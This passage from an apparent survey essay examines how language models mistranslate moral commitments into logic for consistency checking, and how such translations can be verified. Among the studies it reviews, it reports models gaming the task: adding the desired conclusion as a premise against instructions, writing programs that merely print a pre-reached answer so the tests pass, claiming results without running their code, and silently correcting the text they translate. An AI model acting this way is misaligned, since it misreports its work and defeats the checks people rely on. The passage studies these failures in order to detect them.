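Zhang and colleagues also explain why a judge's rejections are less often correct as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, just 8% are correct, because nearly all the translations it rejects come from the much larger faithful group. Someone who used this judge to correct a strong model's translation of their views would mostly replace formulas that were already faithful.

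### Fabricated, mistranslated and omitted premises

Some errors make a task easier for the model. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, use *formalization gaming* for errors that allow a proof to compile when a faithful translation would not have. The definition doesn't require any intent to cheat. They sort unfaithful translations by what goes wrong, which in Ana's case might be:

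- *Mistranslation:* "Ana ought to attend" becomes "Ana attends".
- *Fabrication:* the model adds "Ana's host was relying on her", which the person never wrote.
- *Omission:* the model leaves out F3, that Ana could not do both.
- *Contradiction:* the model writes two premises that cannot both be true, although the text contains no such conflict.

In one study, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 attempted 303 logic problems, 203 of them from FOLIO. When the models wrote the premises and the proof together in Lean, between 87% and 99% of their answers compiled. In some runs, the prompt specified which answer to prove, and in others it also included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof, and the researchers found no sign of systematic gaming.

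Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reviewed 124 wrong answers from these runs and judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. So whether an answer is right is only weak evidence of whether the translation is faithful. Among the wrong answers, the model judged 35% of translations unfaithful with the hint and 16% without it, though only 29 were unfaithful in total.

These runs also produced some encouraging evidence for consistency checking. On a few FOLIO problems, the models proved the conclusion both true and false, and seven of these problems turned out to have contradictory premises. In one story, a premise is that James works in the lab, and the next is that he does not. The proofs exposed contradictions that the experts who wrote the texts had missed.

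The results were worse when the model first translated the premises and then wrote the proof in a separate step. The instructions for the second step prohibited changes to the premises, but GPT-5 added new ones in 107 of 909 runs. In the 105 analysed cases, it added the desired conclusion as a premise in 59, common knowledge in 17, and made-up premises in 13, and it introduced a contradiction in 12. These additions are easy to catch by comparing the formulas before and after the second step.

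DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its premises, but some were wrong from the start. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The correct answer is yes, but proving it also requires the rule that whoever won the most medals in the place where an event was held won the most at that event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The judge missed this error and another in which "a design by Max" had become a design that Max adores.

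The same model can also translate a sentence differently from one run to the next. It translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. Someone who ran a consistency check only once would not find out that the result depended on which translation the model produced.

### Solving the problem before writing the program

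A solver is meant to work out the answer independently of the model. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, tested this independence. They asked three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and a block-stacking task, and examined the reasoning the models wrote beforehand. Although the prompt told them to leave the solving to the program, the models tried out or ruled out possible answers in 85% of 2,000 attempts. They often reached a complete solution before writing any code.

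This usually only wasted effort, because the program then solved the problem again. But 9% of the programs that ran took some or all of the answer from the earlier reasoning, and 47 only printed that answer. When the model's answer was right, these programs passed the usual tests, although no solver had checked anything. When the model's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it gave a correct result, compared with 32% of the programs that solved the problem again.

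This behaviour could be harder to detect in a consistency check. If a model reads Ana's six sentences and decides that they are consistent, it may translate C1 as a rule with an exception for emergencies. If it decides that she is contradicting herself, it may translate C1 as a strict rule. In both cases Z3 checks real formulas, but the verdict is the one the model reached before writing them. Puzzles rarely leave this much freedom in the translation, so the 9% figure doesn't indicate how often this would happen with moral views.

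Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced solving by only about a quarter. Hiding the details was much more effective. In the scheduling problems, the researchers replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as `Person1` and `T1`, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This removed 97% of the solving, measured by the amount of text, without reducing accuracy.

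A moral principle can't be reduced to placeholders so easily, because the model has to translate its wording. A translator could instead fix the dictionary first and then have the model translate each commitment without seeing the others, so that it can't, for example, adjust C1 to agree with C3. The results from the telecommunications code suggest giving the model only the atoms each commitment needs.

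### The word "must"

Formalizing moral commitments requires recognizing obligations, a problem that puzzles don't raise. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took sentences from collections of moral and everyday scenarios, added words such as "must", "should" or "ought to", and asked models whether each sentence expressed an obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday sentences as obligations without such a word and 98% with one. Most of the other models showed a similar increase, which persisted when the question was whether the sentence demanded compliance in all cases.

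People also respond to these words, which is reasonable because "must" changes what a sentence means, but they respond less than GPT-4o does. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average rating of everyday sentences as obligations rose from 1.90 without the words to 3.33 with them, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. A model that relies on the keyword could turn "You should get to the restaurant early", which is advice about finding a table, into a duty.

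The opposite error, missing an obligation stated without a modal word, may matter more for people who state their principles informally. GPT-4o recognized an obligation in only 6% of such sentences from the moral collection, and its average rating was 0.30, compared with 3.11 for people. "A promise is a promise" has no "ought", but most speakers would mean it as C1. Relying on keywords would do less harm in law, where drafters use "must" deliberately. That may be one reason the deontic labels in the telecommunications study were perfect. Park and colleagues reduced the bias by giving the models examples with explanations.

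### How far the figures apply to moral commitments

| Study | Text | What it measured | Some of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horner and colleagues | Telecommunications code | Quality of rules, match with experts | GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 |
| *PolicyKG* | Institutions' policies | Obligation or permission | Mistral, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Zhang and colleagues | University mathematics | Compiling and faithfulness | GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
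| Kim and colleagues | Logic problems | Faithfulness of premises | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Amonkar and colleagues | Schedules and puzzles | Solving before formalizing | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Park and colleagues | Moral and everyday sentences | Recognizing obligations | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B |

Only the last of these studies used moral text, and it involved no formulas. GAAR's 99% accuracy was for arguments that it had already rewritten. Nobody seems to have measured how faithfully a current model translates moral commitments stated in a person's own words into logic.

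Most of the models in the table are also out of date. The mathematics results suggest that newer models would make far fewer outright mistakes, probably in law and logic as well. Newer models are less likely to remove disagreements like those among the three copyright coders, who read the same provisions differently despite their experience. Horner and colleagues point out that only a court can give the authoritative reading of a law, and only for provisions that come up in a case. A person's own commitments are easier to clarify, because the translator can ask the person whether C1 was supposed to cover emergencies.

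## How mistranslation creates false contradictions and hides real ones

Some translation errors don't change the result of a consistency check. If a model reverses C2 in Ana's file, for example, Z3 still finds the conflict between her promise and the verdict that she did nothing wrong. Other errors can produce a *spurious inconsistency*, which is a contradiction among the formulas that is absent from the commitments, or a *hidden inconsistency*, which is a contradiction among the commitments that is missing from the formulas. A person who sees a spurious inconsistency in the report can object to it, but a hidden one never appears there, so it is harder to correct.

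Here is a pair of commitments for each of seven common errors:

| Error | First commitment | Second commitment | Faulty translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idea split into two atoms | Doctors must never deceive patients | Dr Shah did nothing wrong in misleading her patient | Unconnected atoms for "deceive" and "mislead" | Hides |
| Two ideas merged into one | It is wrong to kill a patient | It is not wrong to let a patient die | One atom, "causes the patient's death" | Creates |
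| Permission turned into obligation | You may lie to protect a friend | You may also refuse to lie | "You must lie to protect a friend" | Creates |
| Lost exception | Keep secrets unless someone is in danger | Ben had no duty to keep quiet about a planned attack | "Keep secrets" | Creates |
| Generic sentence turned into "all" | Lying is wrong | Lying to the burglar was not wrong | "Every lie is wrong" | Creates |
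| Dropped premise | It is wrong to eat animals that feel pain | Lobsters feel pain, but eating them is not wrong | No formula for "lobsters feel pain" | Hides |
| Evaluative word treated as a bare fact | The landlord exploited his tenants | The landlord did his tenants no wrong | "Exploited" as an atom unconnected to "wrong" | Hides |

In classical logic and KD, whether a translation error can create or hide a contradiction depends on whether it makes the formulas stronger or weaker. If it makes them stronger, so that the faulty version entails the correct one, it can create a contradiction but never hide one. If it makes them weaker, so that the correct version entails the faulty one, it can only hide a contradiction. Using one atom for two different claims has the same effect as adding a premise that the claims always have the same truth value, so it can only create contradictions. Using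 two atoms for the same claim removes such a premise, so it can only hide them.

Errors of the same type can make a translation either stronger or weaker. Kim and colleagues classify both a missing premise and a missing condition as omissions, but the first makes the formulas weaker and the second makes a rule stronger. The effect also depends on where the mistranslated word appears. Reading "may" as "must" normally strengthens a sentence, but in "If you may leave early, you ought to tell someone", it weakens the rule because the rule then applies in fewer cases.

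The pattern does not hold in answer set programming, where a missing premise can create a contradiction. In the program for Ana's case, for example, leaving out the danger to the cyclist brings back Ana's duty to attend, which contradicts C3.

### Splitting and merging ideas

Splitting seems to be common. *LOGICPO* (2025) reports that models often use different predicates for the same meaning in successive sentences, which is one reason the prover returns "Uncertain" when it should find an answer. In an example from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a model used different predicates even for the same phrase, "referee observer".

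Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, measured how many inferences survive translation. They had GPT-4o and other systems translate the sentences of short science arguments, then tested whether a prover could still derive the conclusions. With one translation per sentence, GPT-4o's formulas preserved only 2.9% of the inferences. With 16 translations per sentence, some combination of them worked for 13.2%. Lee and colleagues describe inconsistent predicates as a critical problem. Some inferences were also lost because the arguments only had to make their conclusions very likely, while the prover required strict entailment. Newer models would probably do better, but a translator who works sentence by sentence without a shared dictionary will probably still miss many contradictions.

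Encouraging a model to reuse atoms reduces splitting but risks merging ideas that the person wants to keep apart. For example, philosophers have long argued about whether killing is worse than letting die. A translator who uses one atom for both decides the question for the person, and the resulting contradiction would look convincing to anyone who reads only the formulas.

Translating evaluative words can hide a real contradiction or create a false one. Most people who say a landlord exploited his tenants mean that he treated them unfairly. If the translator treats "exploited" as a mere description and leaves out that connection, the solver will find no contradiction between saying that he exploited them and saying that he did them no wrong. But adding the rule "exploiting something is always wrong" would create a false contradiction for someone who admires a chess player for exploiting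 an opponent's mistake.

### Permissions and generic principles

If l stands for "you lie to protect your friend", the two permissions in the table are P(l) and P(¬l), which are consistent. Mistranslating P(l) as the obligation O(l) creates a false contradiction, because P(¬l) means ¬O(l). In *PolicyKG*, a small model often mistook permissions for obligations. Moral praise can lead to a subtler version of this error, because "she was right to lie" could mean either that she had to lie or only that lying was acceptable.

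"Lying is wrong" is a *generic* sentence, one that generalizes without a word like "all" or "most". *Moral Principles as Generics* argues that moral principles generalize in the same way as "Tigers are striped", which is true even though some tigers have no stripes. On this view, some moral principles regularly allow exceptions, and others arguably have none. If "Lying is wrong" is such a generic, it doesn't contradict the verdict on the lie to the burglar. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, describe ethicists who want to endorse both a principle and a judgment that the principle implies is false. A translator can put people in that position by reading a generic principle as a universal one, so that it seems to imply something about a case when it doesn't.

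Language models seem prone to this misreading. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) asked 28 models questions such as whether "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" deductively imply "Chuck is cute". The correct answer is no, because Chuck might be an exception. The models averaged 25% correct on inferences of this form. They averaged 75% when the premise was "All cats are cute", which makes the correct answer yes. Some models may have tended to answer yes whatever the premise, and all 28 are now old.

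Reasoning step by step often lowered accuracy, by an average of 11 percentage points among models that otherwise scored above 75% on default reasoning. In some errors, the model treated an exception as a counterexample to the generic sentence. A model that thinks at length about a principle before formalizing it could make the same mistake.

Replacing "all" with "most" is not a safe correction. Kirkpatrick and Sterken point out that "Canadians are right-handed" is false, even though most Canadians are. A defeasible rule, which allows exceptions, is a better translation of "Lying is wrong", unless the person means that lying is always wrong. In that case, the defeasible rule could hide a real contradiction.

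### How the scope of C1 changes the verdict

The narrow-scope and wide-scope readings of C1 show how an error can go in either direction. Given that Ana promised, the narrow reading, p → O(k), contradicts C3. The wide reading, O(p → k), does not, as a model with two worlds shows:

| World | Ana promises (p) | Ana attends (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual world | True | False |
| Only acceptable world | False | False |

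The conditional p → k is true in the only acceptable world because p is false there, so C1 is true. Ana doesn't attend in that world, so attending is not obligatory and C3 is true. F1 is true because she promised in the actual world.

Neither the narrow-scope nor the wide-scope reading of C1 entails the other. A wide-scope translation hides a real contradiction if the person meant the narrow reading, and a narrow-scope translation creates a false one if they meant the wide reading. Even with wide scope, the conflict returns if we treat the promise as something nobody can now undo.

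### How errors add up

Suppose, for illustration, that a model mistranslates 5% of sentences and that the errors are independent. It then translates all of a person's 20 commitments correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real errors probably cluster, because a model that misreads one generic principle is likely to misread others. More than 36% of sets would then be free of errors, but the rest would contain more errors on average.

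Since many errors leave the verdict unchanged, it is also useful to consider how often the verdict itself is wrong. Suppose that 10% of sets of commitments are truly inconsistent, and that the check catches 80% of them but also flags 15% of the consistent sets. For 1,000 people, the results would be:

| Commitments | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
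| Consistent | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 215 flags, or 37%, are right. Catching every inconsistent set would raise that figure to just 43%, but reducing false flags from 15% to 5% of consistent sets would raise it to 64%. The share of flags that are right also depends on how common real inconsistency is. If half of all sets were inconsistent, 84% of the flags would be right at the original error rates. That rate of inconsistency may be more realistic for people with many strict principles.

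In some other applications, real contradictions are so rare that it makes sense to treat every flag as a translation error. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a system that checks explanations of why one sentence follows from another. It tests whether "False" follows from the translated premises, which happens only if they are contradictory. If it does, a language model revises the premises to remove the contradiction. In the example of 1,000 people, this policy would remove the 80 real contradictions along with the 135 spurious ones.

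A false contradiction can also appear when the formulas are correct. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found models reporting "Contradiction" without running the code they had written. When the researchers ran it, the solver returned "Neutral".

### An audit of contradictions in moral answers

In their study of moral answers, Nokhiz and colleagues report contradictions that a solver would not find either. They wrote four scenarios and, for each scenario and each of three ethical schools, three questions that framed the issue differently. Three models answered all 36 questions, which gave the researchers 108 answers to translate into modal logic. For each set of three questions, they then compared each model's answers in pairs.

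The paper's tables count 19 of the 108 pairs (18%) as contradictory. The headline figure of 78% comes from one scenario under deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, where seven of the nine pairs are counted as contradictory. In this scenario, an elderly mother with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child comforts her by saying that he is at the shop. Two of the published averages are also too high. The tables report 22% for utilitarianism and about 14% for virtue ethics, but the individual entries average 19% and 8%.

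The paper's main deontological example compares two answers by Llama-3.1-8B about the mother. In one, the moral correctness of the choice "depends on" motivations and consequences. In the other, it depends on weighing honesty against protecting her from harm and considering the long-term consequences. With shorter symbols, the crucial formulas are:

- M ↔ B
- M ↔ O(W ∧ E)

M means that the choice is morally correct, and B means that the decision is based on motivations and consequences. W means that someone weighs honesty against the need to protect the mother, and E means that someone considers the long-term consequences. The two formulas entail B ↔ O(W ∧ E). Nokhiz and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency because one side describes a decision and the other states an obligation. But a biconditional only requires its two sides to have the same truth value, not the same meaning. "Paris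 is in France if and only if lying is wrong" is true if both parts are true.

All 11 formulas from the two answers can be true together. Take a single world that is the only possible world and also the only acceptable one. In it, the child tells the lie and not the truth, and the lie is not a straightforward violation of the duty to tell the truth. Every other atom is true. With only one world, "necessarily", "possibly" and "obligatorily" make no difference to whether a statement is true, so the formulas are easy to check:

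- Two of the formulas state that an atom is necessarily true, and both atoms are true.
- Both sides of each biconditional are true.
- The other seven formulas are conditionals with true "then" parts. One of these parts is that the lie is not necessarily a straightforward violation of the duty to tell the truth.

The formulas for Llama's third answer are also true in this world if their new atoms are true, so none of the three Llama pairs behind the 78% is contradictory. The biconditionals were also poor translations, because "whether you need a coat depends on the weather" doesn't mean that you need a coat if and only if there is weather.

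The other four pairs are satisfiable too. Two come from GPT-OSS-20B. In one answer, a strict Kantian ethic forbids any lie, and in another, Kantian ethics permits a lie to someone who has lost mental capacity. The formulas for these answers conflict only if a strict Kantian ethic applies, and that premise is not among them. For the second pair, Nokhiz and colleagues also had to assume that "strict deontology" and "Kantian deontology" are the same, an example of merging. All three answers defended the comforting lie, so the verdict was stable although the interpretation of Kant varied.

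In one Mistral pair, respecting the mother's right to the truth is a duty in one answer and only possibly a duty in the other, which is a difference of emphasis. The last pair is closer to a real conflict. In one answer there is a universal duty to tell the truth, while in the other the morality of the lie depends on individual values, but no formula connects the two ideas.

### The library example and a hidden reversal

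The utilitarian example, about dividing a library budget, needs several additions before a solver would find a contradiction. Let D stand for spreading the money evenly across smaller branches and H for favouring busy branches. In one of Llama's answers, spreading the money is a "morally correct decision", which the annotators translated as O(D). This may turn a permission into an obligation, since there can be more than one morally correct choice. In the other answer, favouring busy branches "could be considered morally justifiable". The annotators translated that as ◇◇H, literally "it is possibly possible that the manager favours busy branches". To derive a contradiction, someone would have to:

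- add □¬(D ∧ H), the premise that the manager cannot do both
- assert that the manager takes a utilitarian perspective and favours busy branches, because the formulas lead to ◇◇H only under those conditions
- replace ◇◇H with P(H), because ◇ means "possible" in the paper's logic and P means "permitted"

With these changes, KD with closure under necessary consequence produces a contradiction, because O(D) implies that H is forbidden. But the second answer goes on to recommend serving all branches as more equitable, so the two answers recommend similar policies.

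The study also reports no contradictions in a case where Llama reversed itself more clearly. When asked about the library in terms of duties, Llama first favoured the busy branches. In its second answer, it called even distribution morally justifiable and warned that expanding only the busy branches could amount to discrimination. In its third, it favoured the busy branches again. The annotators had used a different atom for favouring the busy branches in each answer, and separate predicates for "morally defensible" and "morally justifiable". Shared atoms alone would not have produced a strict contradiction, since two policies can both be justifiable. But the answers still give conflicting advice about where to spend the money.

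### What the study does show, and what its rates would need

Despite these problems, the answers are good evidence that small models' moral advice can change when the framing changes. In a scenario about an employee who has repeatedly broken company rules but shows remorse, one answer from GPT-OSS-20B was that keeping the employee could be morally correct with proper safeguards, and another was that the company should dismiss the employee. Nokhiz and colleagues counted that pair as contradictory, and the verdict did change between the two answers.

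Their method compared answers only within one ethical school, so it does not cover an even clearer change. GPT-OSS-20B called rigid truth-telling morally questionable when asked about the duty to protect the mother from harm, but called telling the truth the morally preferable choice when a similar question was about her well-being.

Some changes may have been reasonable, because the questions differed in more than wording. One question about the employee emphasized financial ruin for the family, and another emphasized the risk of a breakdown in discipline. In the dementia scenario, "Is this morally correct?" sometimes referred to lying and sometimes to telling the truth. In *Position*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that each allows justified inconsistency. Measuring a contradiction rate therefore requires defining which changes count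 as contradictions.

Formal logic may be unnecessary if the aim is only to measure unstable verdicts. *TrolleyBench* asks models for yes-or-no answers to dilemmas and follow-up questions, so nobody has to translate a paragraph into formulas. But yes-or-no answers omit the models' reasons, which can be inconsistent even when the verdict stays the same.

To support the published rates, the researchers would need to translate each group of answers with a shared dictionary, write out every connecting premise and run a solver on each pair. A second team could translate the same answers independently to show how much the rates depend on the annotators. The models should answer each question several times, since some of the variation may be random rather than caused by framing. More answers would also make the rates more precise. With only three answers per model, each answer appears in two of the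 three pairs, so a single unusual answer can produce a contradiction rate of 67%.

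## Ways to check a translation against the original text

A translator can compare the formulas with the original wording or with other translations, and can ask the person questions. Each method misses some errors that could create or hide a contradiction. Few people checking their own moral views have a second team to translate them again, and nobody has a translation of C1 already known to match what a particular person means by it.

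### Back-translation

Back-translation turns a formula into English so that someone can compare it with the original sentence. GAAR does this before judging whether a reconstructed argument is faithful. If a person wrote "Keep your promises unless someone is in danger" and the translator produced p → O(k), the back-translation would be "If Ana promised to attend, she ought to attend", which makes it easy to see that the exception is missing.

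Translating a formula back into English is a useful check only if the English is as exact as the formula. A language model might render p → O(k) as "Ana should keep her promise", which fits the original on almost any reading. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that models could explain access policies consistently and still fail to reconstruct policies with the same meaning. Fixed templates, such as "If …, it is obligatory that …", produce clumsier sentences but leave less room for loose paraphrase.

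*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) uses templates to turn translated rules about who may see or change records back into sentences. A language model then compares each sentence with its source. When the researchers inserted 650 errors, such as a wrong person or a permission turned into a prohibition, the model caught 94.6% of them. Of 714 real translations, 31 contained errors. The model and a few simple automatic tests caught 26 of these, while sending 10.5% of all the sentences to a person for review.

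Four of the 31 faulty translations had lost a condition, which is a worrying error in a moral principle, and the check missed three of the four. This is probably because the model only had to judge whether the source contained the rule, and a rule can seem to be there even when its "unless" is missing. A better check would also test whether the rule contains everything in the source.

Even a strong model may find one error in a translation and overlook others. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) tested whether eight models could find every mismatch between mathematical statements and their Lean translations. GPT-6 Astra distinguished faithful translations from unfaithful ones with a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, but it found all the mismatches in only 34.3% of the unfaithful translations, and in 4.5% of those with two or more. A translator who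 corrects one error should therefore compare the translation with the original again.

### Round-trip verification

In round-trip verification, a model formalizes a sentence, translates the formula back into English, and then formalizes that English without seeing the original. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. If a rule failed, a language model decided which of the three steps had gone wrong, and the system repaired that step and redid the later ones. The researchers compared this with starting again from the original text. Each method had up to three attempts. The table shows the percentage of rules that passed:

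| Rules and model | No repair | Starting again | Repairing one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 85.5 | 78.9 |

GPT-5.2 did worse with targeted repair because it attributed errors to the first step almost every time. When Claude diagnosed the errors and GPT-5.2 did everything else, 90.7% of the traffic rules and 94.7% of the wildlife rules passed.

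A rule can pass the solver's test even if its translation is unfaithful, so the researchers had a small language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. They counted a rule as having drifted if this model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. After targeted repair, rules that failed the solver's test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. Repair doesn't seem to have made passing less meaningful, even though it aims at agreement between formulas rather than agreement with the law. Between 7.5% and 25.0% of passing rules had drifted before repair, depending on the model and the type of rule, and between 9.4% and 24.2% afterwards.

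A failed round trip is still poor evidence that a formula is wrong. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing the results, and judged 13 of the 14 passing ones and 8 of the 11 failing ones faithful. The others had only minor faults. So in many failures, the first formula was fine and a later step went wrong. Exceptions caused some of the most persistent failures, because the back-translation turned an exception into a positive statement and the last step then reversed its meaning.

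The more serious weakness is that a mistake in the first step can survive the whole trip:

1. The person writes, "Keep your promises unless someone is in danger."
2. The model writes p → O(k), without the exception.
3. The back-translation is "If Ana promised to attend, she ought to attend."
4. The model formalizes this as p → O(k).

The two formulas are identical, so the translation passes. The model does not use the original sentence after step 2, so it could restore the exception only by accident. If steps 3 and 4 are flawless, the translation passes regardless of any error in step 2. The test probably worked as well as it did on Texas law because rules that are hard to translate the first time are also hard to translate the second time. It is a reasonable way to pick out difficult sentences in a long list, but it cannot show whether C1 has an exception.

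### Probing the consequences

Another approach applies the philosophers' inferential criteria of adequacy, by testing whether a formula implies what the original implies and nothing more.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) automated this for mathematics. In one example, the theorem is that a continuous function on a suitable set reaches a maximum, meaning that some point x has a value at least as high as that of every point y. A faulty translation swaps the order of "some x" and "every y", so that for every y there is some x with a value at least as high. This is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts the faulty version and a prover can prove it, but it doesn't imply that a maximum exists.

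Their method has a language model read the English statement and write probes, which are further statements that should or should not follow from it. Lean then tests how each probe relates to the formula. They built a benchmark of more than 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements, over half of which they had altered, for instance by swapping quantifiers or dropping an assumption. With each method set to reject about 3% of the faithful translations, the detection rates were:

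| Method | Altered translations detected |
|---|---|
| Checking that Lean accepts the statement | 11.4% |
| Trying to prove the statement | 41.2% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% |
| Asking a language model to judge | 63.3% |
| General probes | 83.2% |
| Probes aimed at particular kinds of error | 89.6% |

The last figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers designed the probes to catch the same kinds of error that they had put into the benchmark. Better evidence comes from 384 unaltered translations written by a model, some faithful and some not. On these, the method agreed with expert annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (κ = 0.77, compared with 0.81), while a language model acting as judge agreed with them less (κ = 0.58).

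For moral commitments, the person has to say what follows, since no prover knows what they meant. Take C1 as p → O(k). This formula entails (p ∧ d) → O(k), that Ana ought to attend even if the cyclist is in danger and she can help. The translator can ask about the same pattern in a case that the person has no stake in: "Leila promised to meet a colleague for coffee. On the way she finds an injured child who needs her help. According to your principle, ought she still to go for coffee?" The answer affects whether C1 and C3 conflict:

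| Answer | Translation of C1 | With C3 and the facts |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, a promise is a promise." | p → O(k) | Conflict |
| "No, an emergency cancels it." | (p ∧ ¬d) → O(k) | No conflict |
| "It still counts, but the child matters more." | p leads to a prima facie duty | No conflict |

The question needs the words "according to your principle" because a "no" to whether Leila ought to go could mean either that the formula is too strong or that the person has just realized they don't believe what they wrote. Someone who answers, "By my principle, she should go, but that can't be right," has confirmed the translation and found a real conflict without using a solver.

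Probes also need to catch formulas that are too weak. If the person says that, on an ordinary day, Leila's promise gives her a duty to go, then the wide-scope formula O(p → k) is too weak, because O(k) does not follow from it and p. In Mohammad and Sheikh's tests, leaving out one of the two directions of implication lowered the F1 score from 0.91 to 0.80.

One drawback of probing is the number of questions it takes. Mohammad and Sheikh chose each question based on earlier results and needed about nine, instead of 28, to detect 87% of the altered translations. Checking twenty commitments this way would still take about 180 questions, so it makes sense to probe only those that are already part of a conflict.

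### Agreement among several translations

Translating the same sentence several times can show which questions about its meaning are worth asking. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* translated each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, and 12 of them produced formulas that were not equivalent. One cause was a pair of rules for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, which didn't make clear which rule applied at exactly 200. The solver found that value by looking for a case that one formula allowed and another ruled out.

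In the same study, a model then rewrote the 12 requirements until all five translations agreed. The new wording was clearer, but the model had chosen which reading to keep, so a person still had to review it. With C1, the solver might return a case in which Ana promised, the cyclist is in danger and Ana has no duty to attend. A translation with an exception allows this case, unlike a strict one. The translator can turn the case directly into the question about Leila.

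Some contradictions appear only under certain readings. Suppose C1 might have an exception for emergencies, and "did nothing wrong" in C3 may mean either that Ana had no obligation to attend or that she deserves no blame. Of the four combinations, only C1 without the exception and C3 read as "no obligation" contradict each other. The report should state that combination: "If you think promises bind even in emergencies, and you mean that Ana had no duty to attend, these two views conflict." It should not call the person 25% inconsistent or count how many of the model's translations led to a conflict. Such counts measure how often the model produces a reading, not how likely the person is to have meant it.

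A contradiction that appears in every translation is more likely to be in the original text, but the agreement is weaker evidence than the number of translations might suggest, because translators can make the same mistake. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) compared rules that one of them and three language models had separately derived from five access policies in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*. The rules were supposed to list requests that a system must always refuse. Among rules based on explicit restrictions, such as "only X may do this", 16 of the human's 23 and 63 of the models' 109 would have refused something that the policy allows. Fifteen sentences were mistranslated by everyone who formalized them.

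The error came from the wording of the text. "Only" restricted what one section of a policy allowed, but other sections could grant the same permission to other people. Anyone reading the sentence by itself would probably make the same error. Someone describing their moral views may similarly write "Lying is wrong" and give an exception several paragraphs later. A model given only one commitment may miss its exceptions, but giving it all the commitments may lead it to adjust one to fit another.

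Models can also agree because they fill a gap in the same way. Feng and colleagues removed the context from 85 mathematical statements so that the faithfulness of each translation depended on an unstated choice. GPT-6 Astra recognized the missing choice in only 28.2% of cases. For 52 of the 85 statements, it judged both versions correctly with the context but gave a definite verdict in all three runs without it. Using a different model helps only a little. When Habib and colleagues combined their original judge with one from another model family, missed errors fell from five to four.

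### Contradictions that the translator repairs

A model's translation may also correct a mistake in the original without marking the change. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this *silent correction* in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning, altered each one to make it invalid, and tested whether the translations were provable. A faithful translation of an invalid step should not be provable. In one case, a system's translation declared x a natural number in a problem containing the equation 3ˣ = 5. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the premises became contradictory and the false conclusion followed from them.

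All four systems trained specially for formalization often silently corrected the text they were translating. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did this much less. The specialized systems had probably learned to treat a translation as good if a prover could prove it. Similarly, a translator biased toward reading sensible people as consistent could remove a contradiction from someone's moral views, and the resulting "satisfiable" would falsely reassure them.

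One can test a translator beforehand by adding a known contradiction in ordinary prose to a copy of the person's commitments, such as "Never reveal a secret, whatever happens" and "Ben was free to reveal his sister's secret". If the solver reports no conflict, there is little reason to trust its result on the real list.

### Asking the person to confirm

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a web tool in which a translation takes effect only when the user applies it. The user describes a fact, assumption or rule in plain English, and a language model proposes a formal version. The tool automatically rejects malformed proposals, and a second model call adds notes about possible problems, such as a mismatch with the request. The user then sees the proposal in formal notation and as a sentence, and can refine, cancel or apply it.

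Templates produce the sentences and mark each rule as strict or defeasible. C1 would appear as "IF Ana promised to attend the dinner THEN NECESSARILY Ana ought to attend" if strict, or with "NORMALLY" in place of "NECESSARILY" if defeasible. Users can see that difference without knowing any logic. Split atoms, such as separate ones for deceiving and misleading a patient, are harder to notice because each sentence looks fine by itself. Bowers and colleagues also note that two runs may propose different formalizations of the same request, one reusing an existing atom and the other introducing a new one. They report no study of how well users spot such errors.

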